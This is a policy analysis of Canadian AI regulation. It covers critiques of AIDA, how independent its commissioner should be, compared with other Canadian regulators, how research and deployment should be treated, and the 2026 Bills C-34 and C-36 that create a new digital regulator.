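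Three of their five lessons concern what an AI law should cover, and each affects enforcement. They wanted Canadian law to be compatible with the EU's AI Act, ideally with mutual recognition, so that a Canadian regulator could accept an assessment a company had already done for Europe. They also wanted the law to bind government, because citizens cannot choose a different police force or tax authority. Finally, they warned that AIDA was open to constitutional challenge after the Supreme Court's 2023 opinion on the Impact Assessment Act, so a company facing a large fine might have contested the statute itself. They suggested that Ottawa and the provinces design a joint scheme.

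### Who the commissioner should answer to

Fraser and Dykema thought that having the AI and Data Commissioner report to the Minister would undermine the office's "independence, credibility and authority", and they called the model "out of line with Canadian norms". They wrote that a future commissioner should be an independent officer of Parliament, and gave the Privacy Commissioner, the Competition Commissioner, the Human Rights Commissioner and the Auditor General as examples.

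Of the four, only the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner are officers of Parliament. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026) calls the Privacy Commissioner an "Agent of Parliament", which means the same thing. There is no single Human Rights Commissioner. The nearest equivalent is the Chief Commissioner of the Canadian Human Rights Commission, whom cabinet appoints without a vote in Parliament but cannot dismiss alone. The Commissioner of Competition has far less legal protection.

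| Office | Who appoints | Term and removal | Annual report goes to | Where the office sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General | Cabinet, after both Houses approve | 10 years; removal needs a request from both Houses | House of Commons | Its own office |
| Privacy Commissioner | Cabinet, after both Houses approve | 7 years; removal needs a request from both Houses | Parliament | Its own office |
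| Chief Commissioner, Canadian Human Rights Commission | Cabinet | Up to 7 years; removal needs a request from both Houses | Parliament | Its own commission |
| Commissioner of Competition | Cabinet | No term in the Competition Act; cabinet can remove | The Minister, who tables it in Parliament | Competition Bureau, within ISED |
| AI and Data Commissioner (2022 text of AIDA) | The Minister | No term in the bill; the Minister could probably replace | No separate report required | ISED |

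The Competition Bureau is an awkward case for the article's argument because it calls itself an independent law enforcement agency yet belongs to ISED, the department that would have housed the AI and Data Commissioner. Its independence comes mostly from how the Competition Act divides the work. The Act gives the power to investigate directly to the Commissioner of Competition. The Minister can order the Commissioner to open an inquiry, or to look further into one the Commissioner has dropped, but cannot order the Commissioner to close one. To get most remedies, the Commissioner must persuade the Competition Tribunal, whose members include Federal Court judges, or send the evidence to prosecutors.

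Under a similar AI law, a commissioner inside ISED could have audited the hypothetical Winnipeg hiring tool even if the Minister objected, and then asked a tribunal to order the company to stop using graduation dates. Even the amended AIDA would have left that order to the Minister.

A regulator can have real independence without being an agent of Parliament. Chantal Bernier, a former interim federal privacy commissioner now at the law firm Dentons, made this point about a later bill in National Magazine's *Is the feds' digital privacy bill enlightened or uncertain?*. She said that neither the Competition Bureau nor the CRTC, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, is an agent of Parliament, but that both operate effectively.

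Fraser and Dykema's claim about Canadian norms is also too broad. The Minister of Health can legally order recalls of dangerous drugs and consumer products, and Health Canada officials do the work under that minister. AIDA's order powers were much like these. The better objection to AIDA is that its Minister was also responsible for promoting the industry, which is not the Minister of Health's role with drug companies. Practice abroad also varies. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, but it leaves supervision of general-purpose models to the European Commission, which also funds and promotes AI.

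### Which protections would have counted

The way a commissioner is appointed is probably the least important of the possible safeguards. Cabinet formally appoints even the Auditor General, and a government with a majority in both Houses can usually get its candidate approved, though the vote forces it to defend its choice in public.

Control of individual cases matters most, since the main fear about AIDA was that a minister would drop or start an investigation for political reasons. But a commissioner can't rely on that control without security of tenure, which even the amended AIDA did not provide. The Commissioner of Competition has little more legal security, although cabinet would decide on any dismissal, and it would attract a lot of attention.

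A regulator's funding is harder to protect. The Competition Bureau's budget comes through ISED, so a government could slow the Bureau's work without intervening in any case. Officers of Parliament are only somewhat better protected, since most of them still depend on the government to propose their funding to Parliament.

Fraser and Dykema could have made a stronger argument than their list of examples. They wanted the law to cover government, which would have made the commissioner responsible for investigating the AI systems of the police, the tax agency and the immigration department. A civil servant who reports to one minister is badly placed to order another minister's department to switch off a system. A law of that scope seems almost to require an officer of Parliament, or someone with the same tenure. AIDA covered only companies, so a commissioner with secure tenure and control of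 cases, backed by a separate tribunal, would have answered most of the objection.

### Research and deployment

The fifth lesson was that companies should have to assess, document and reduce risks when they deploy AI products, and that any rules for research should have "a light touch". Fraser and Dykema complained that AIDA covered "the most basic research and development".

The 2022 text had no exemption for research. Because it covered only international and interprovincial trade, it would probably not have applied to a professor who published a paper, but it would have applied to a company's laboratory. A start-up that built ten prototypes and sold one would have had to classify all ten, as their developer, and record its reasons. It would also have had to assess and reduce the risks of any high-impact prototype. Each failure to meet these duties could have been a regulatory offence.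 If the full duties applied only at deployment, the start-up would do that work once. Regulations might have let companies wait until a release was near, but nobody could count on that before the regulations existed.

Some of AIDA's duties already worked the way Fraser and Dykema wanted. For example, only those who supplied or operated a high-impact system would have had to publish a description of it. The government had also said in its companion document that publishing an open-source model would not by itself count as supplying an AI system.

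Their reason for the lesson, that AI reasonably presents a risk of harm only "when it's deployed and used", goes too far. A developer can leak or misuse personal information while assembling training data, which is why AIDA's crime of using unlawfully obtained information covered design and development. A system with internet access during testing can interfere with other people's computers before it has any customers. If the Winnipeg company tested its hiring tool on real vacancies, the older applicants it marked down would lose those jobs even if the company called the test a pilot.

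If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and it turns out to be dangerous, an order to stop supplying it comes too late, because people will already have copies. The safeguards have to be in place before release, so someone must have a duty to test them during development.

The EU's AI Act deals with most of this without regulating every experiment. It exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must also document how it built and tested the system. A similar Canadian law would have met Fraser and Dykema's wishes for compatibility and for sparing researchers.

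It would also have given a commissioner something to audit. The Winnipeg company made its mistake during development, when it chose to feed graduation dates into its ranking. If the law required no records from that stage, an auditor could still find the age bias by testing the tool, but would struggle to establish whether the company had looked for it. The company's due-diligence defence would depend on whether it had looked.

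### The bills of 2026

Fraser and Dykema thought it "inevitable" that a future government would try again to regulate AI. The next government did so piecemeal. In May 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon to the new post of Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. A national AI strategy followed on 4 June 2026. According to Lethbridge News Now, it aimed to increase Canadians' use of AI and outlined $2.3 billion in new and expanded funding. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) notes that the strategy also signalled targeted laws on AI risks.

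Two bills came within days. Bill C-34, on online safety, would impose a duty to act "responsibly" on the companies behind AI chatbots. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that they would have to lower the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced on 15 June, would replace the private-sector privacy law, this time without an AI act attached. The law firm Fasken (2026) says that tying privacy reform to AIDA drew wide criticism and slowed Bill C-27. Bill C-36 would give people a right to have a human explain how an automated decision about them was made, but neither bill replaces AIDA's general duties on high-impact systems.

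Both bills rely on one new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. Cabinet would appoint its five full-time members, and the Commission could make binding orders and impose administrative monetary penalties, according to Gowling WLG. One member would serve as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner and take over the private-sector work of the current Privacy Commissioner, who would then oversee only the public sector. Companies could appeal penalties and orders to the Federal Court, according to the Department of Justice Canada.

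This regulator would be more independent of the government than AIDA's Commissioner, because it would be a separate body with its own powers, but less independent than the Privacy Commissioner is now. According to McCarthy Tétrault, cabinet would have more control over appointment and dismissal, the new privacy commissioner would have no fixed term and would report to Parliament only through a minister, and the minister could direct some of the commissioner's actions. Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, calls the change "a serious downgrade in independence".

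Fraser criticized the bill on the day Solomon introduced it, in posts reproduced in Routine Proceedings' *A privacy bill that takes away from the Privacy Commissioner* (2026). He wrote that he had "regularly butted heads" with privacy commissioners for more than 20 years but found it "frankly shocking" to sideline their office in favour of a body that did not yet exist. He thought that a "super-regulator" for business reporting to the government instead of Parliament "may be this bill's undoing". His concern about ministers was therefore not confined to AIDA or to the article he wrote with Dykema.

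Fraser went further in National Magazine, where he worried that the new privacy commissioner could end up taking direction from a minister. He also objected that the people investigating a company would share an office and staff with those deciding its case. He proposed letting the existing Privacy Commissioner recommend orders and penalties, and making the new Commission the appeal tribunal. That is close to the privacy part of the 2022 bill and separates investigation from decision much as competition law does.

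Government officials defended the merger on practical grounds, telling reporters that privacy and the regulation of technology overlap considerably and giving children's data as an example, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026). McCarthy Tétrault adds that independence is a different question when overseeing government than when regulating private companies. The distinction is sound, but it does not address Fraser's worry about direction from a minister. Teresa Scassa expects the Commission to fall under the minister of industry. If so, a minister responsible for economic growth would again have influence over the regulator of the companies meant to provide that growth.

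Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne called the introduction of Bill C-36 "a pivotal step for privacy in Canada" in his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). In the meantime, he has continued to apply the old law to AI. On 23 November 2026, he told a Commons committee studying AI in pricing that companies need meaningful consent to use personal information, and he announced a consultation on prices tailored to individuals.

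Solomon said in June that the bills before Parliament gave the government the tools it needed on AI, Osman (2026) reported in The Logic, a business news site. Most of those tools will not be available for some time. Bill C-36 was still waiting for its second-reading debate in August (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). Bill C-34 was in committee on 1 December, when Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 of them to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. Setting up the regulator would take about 18 months, so the two laws would not be fully in place before 2028.
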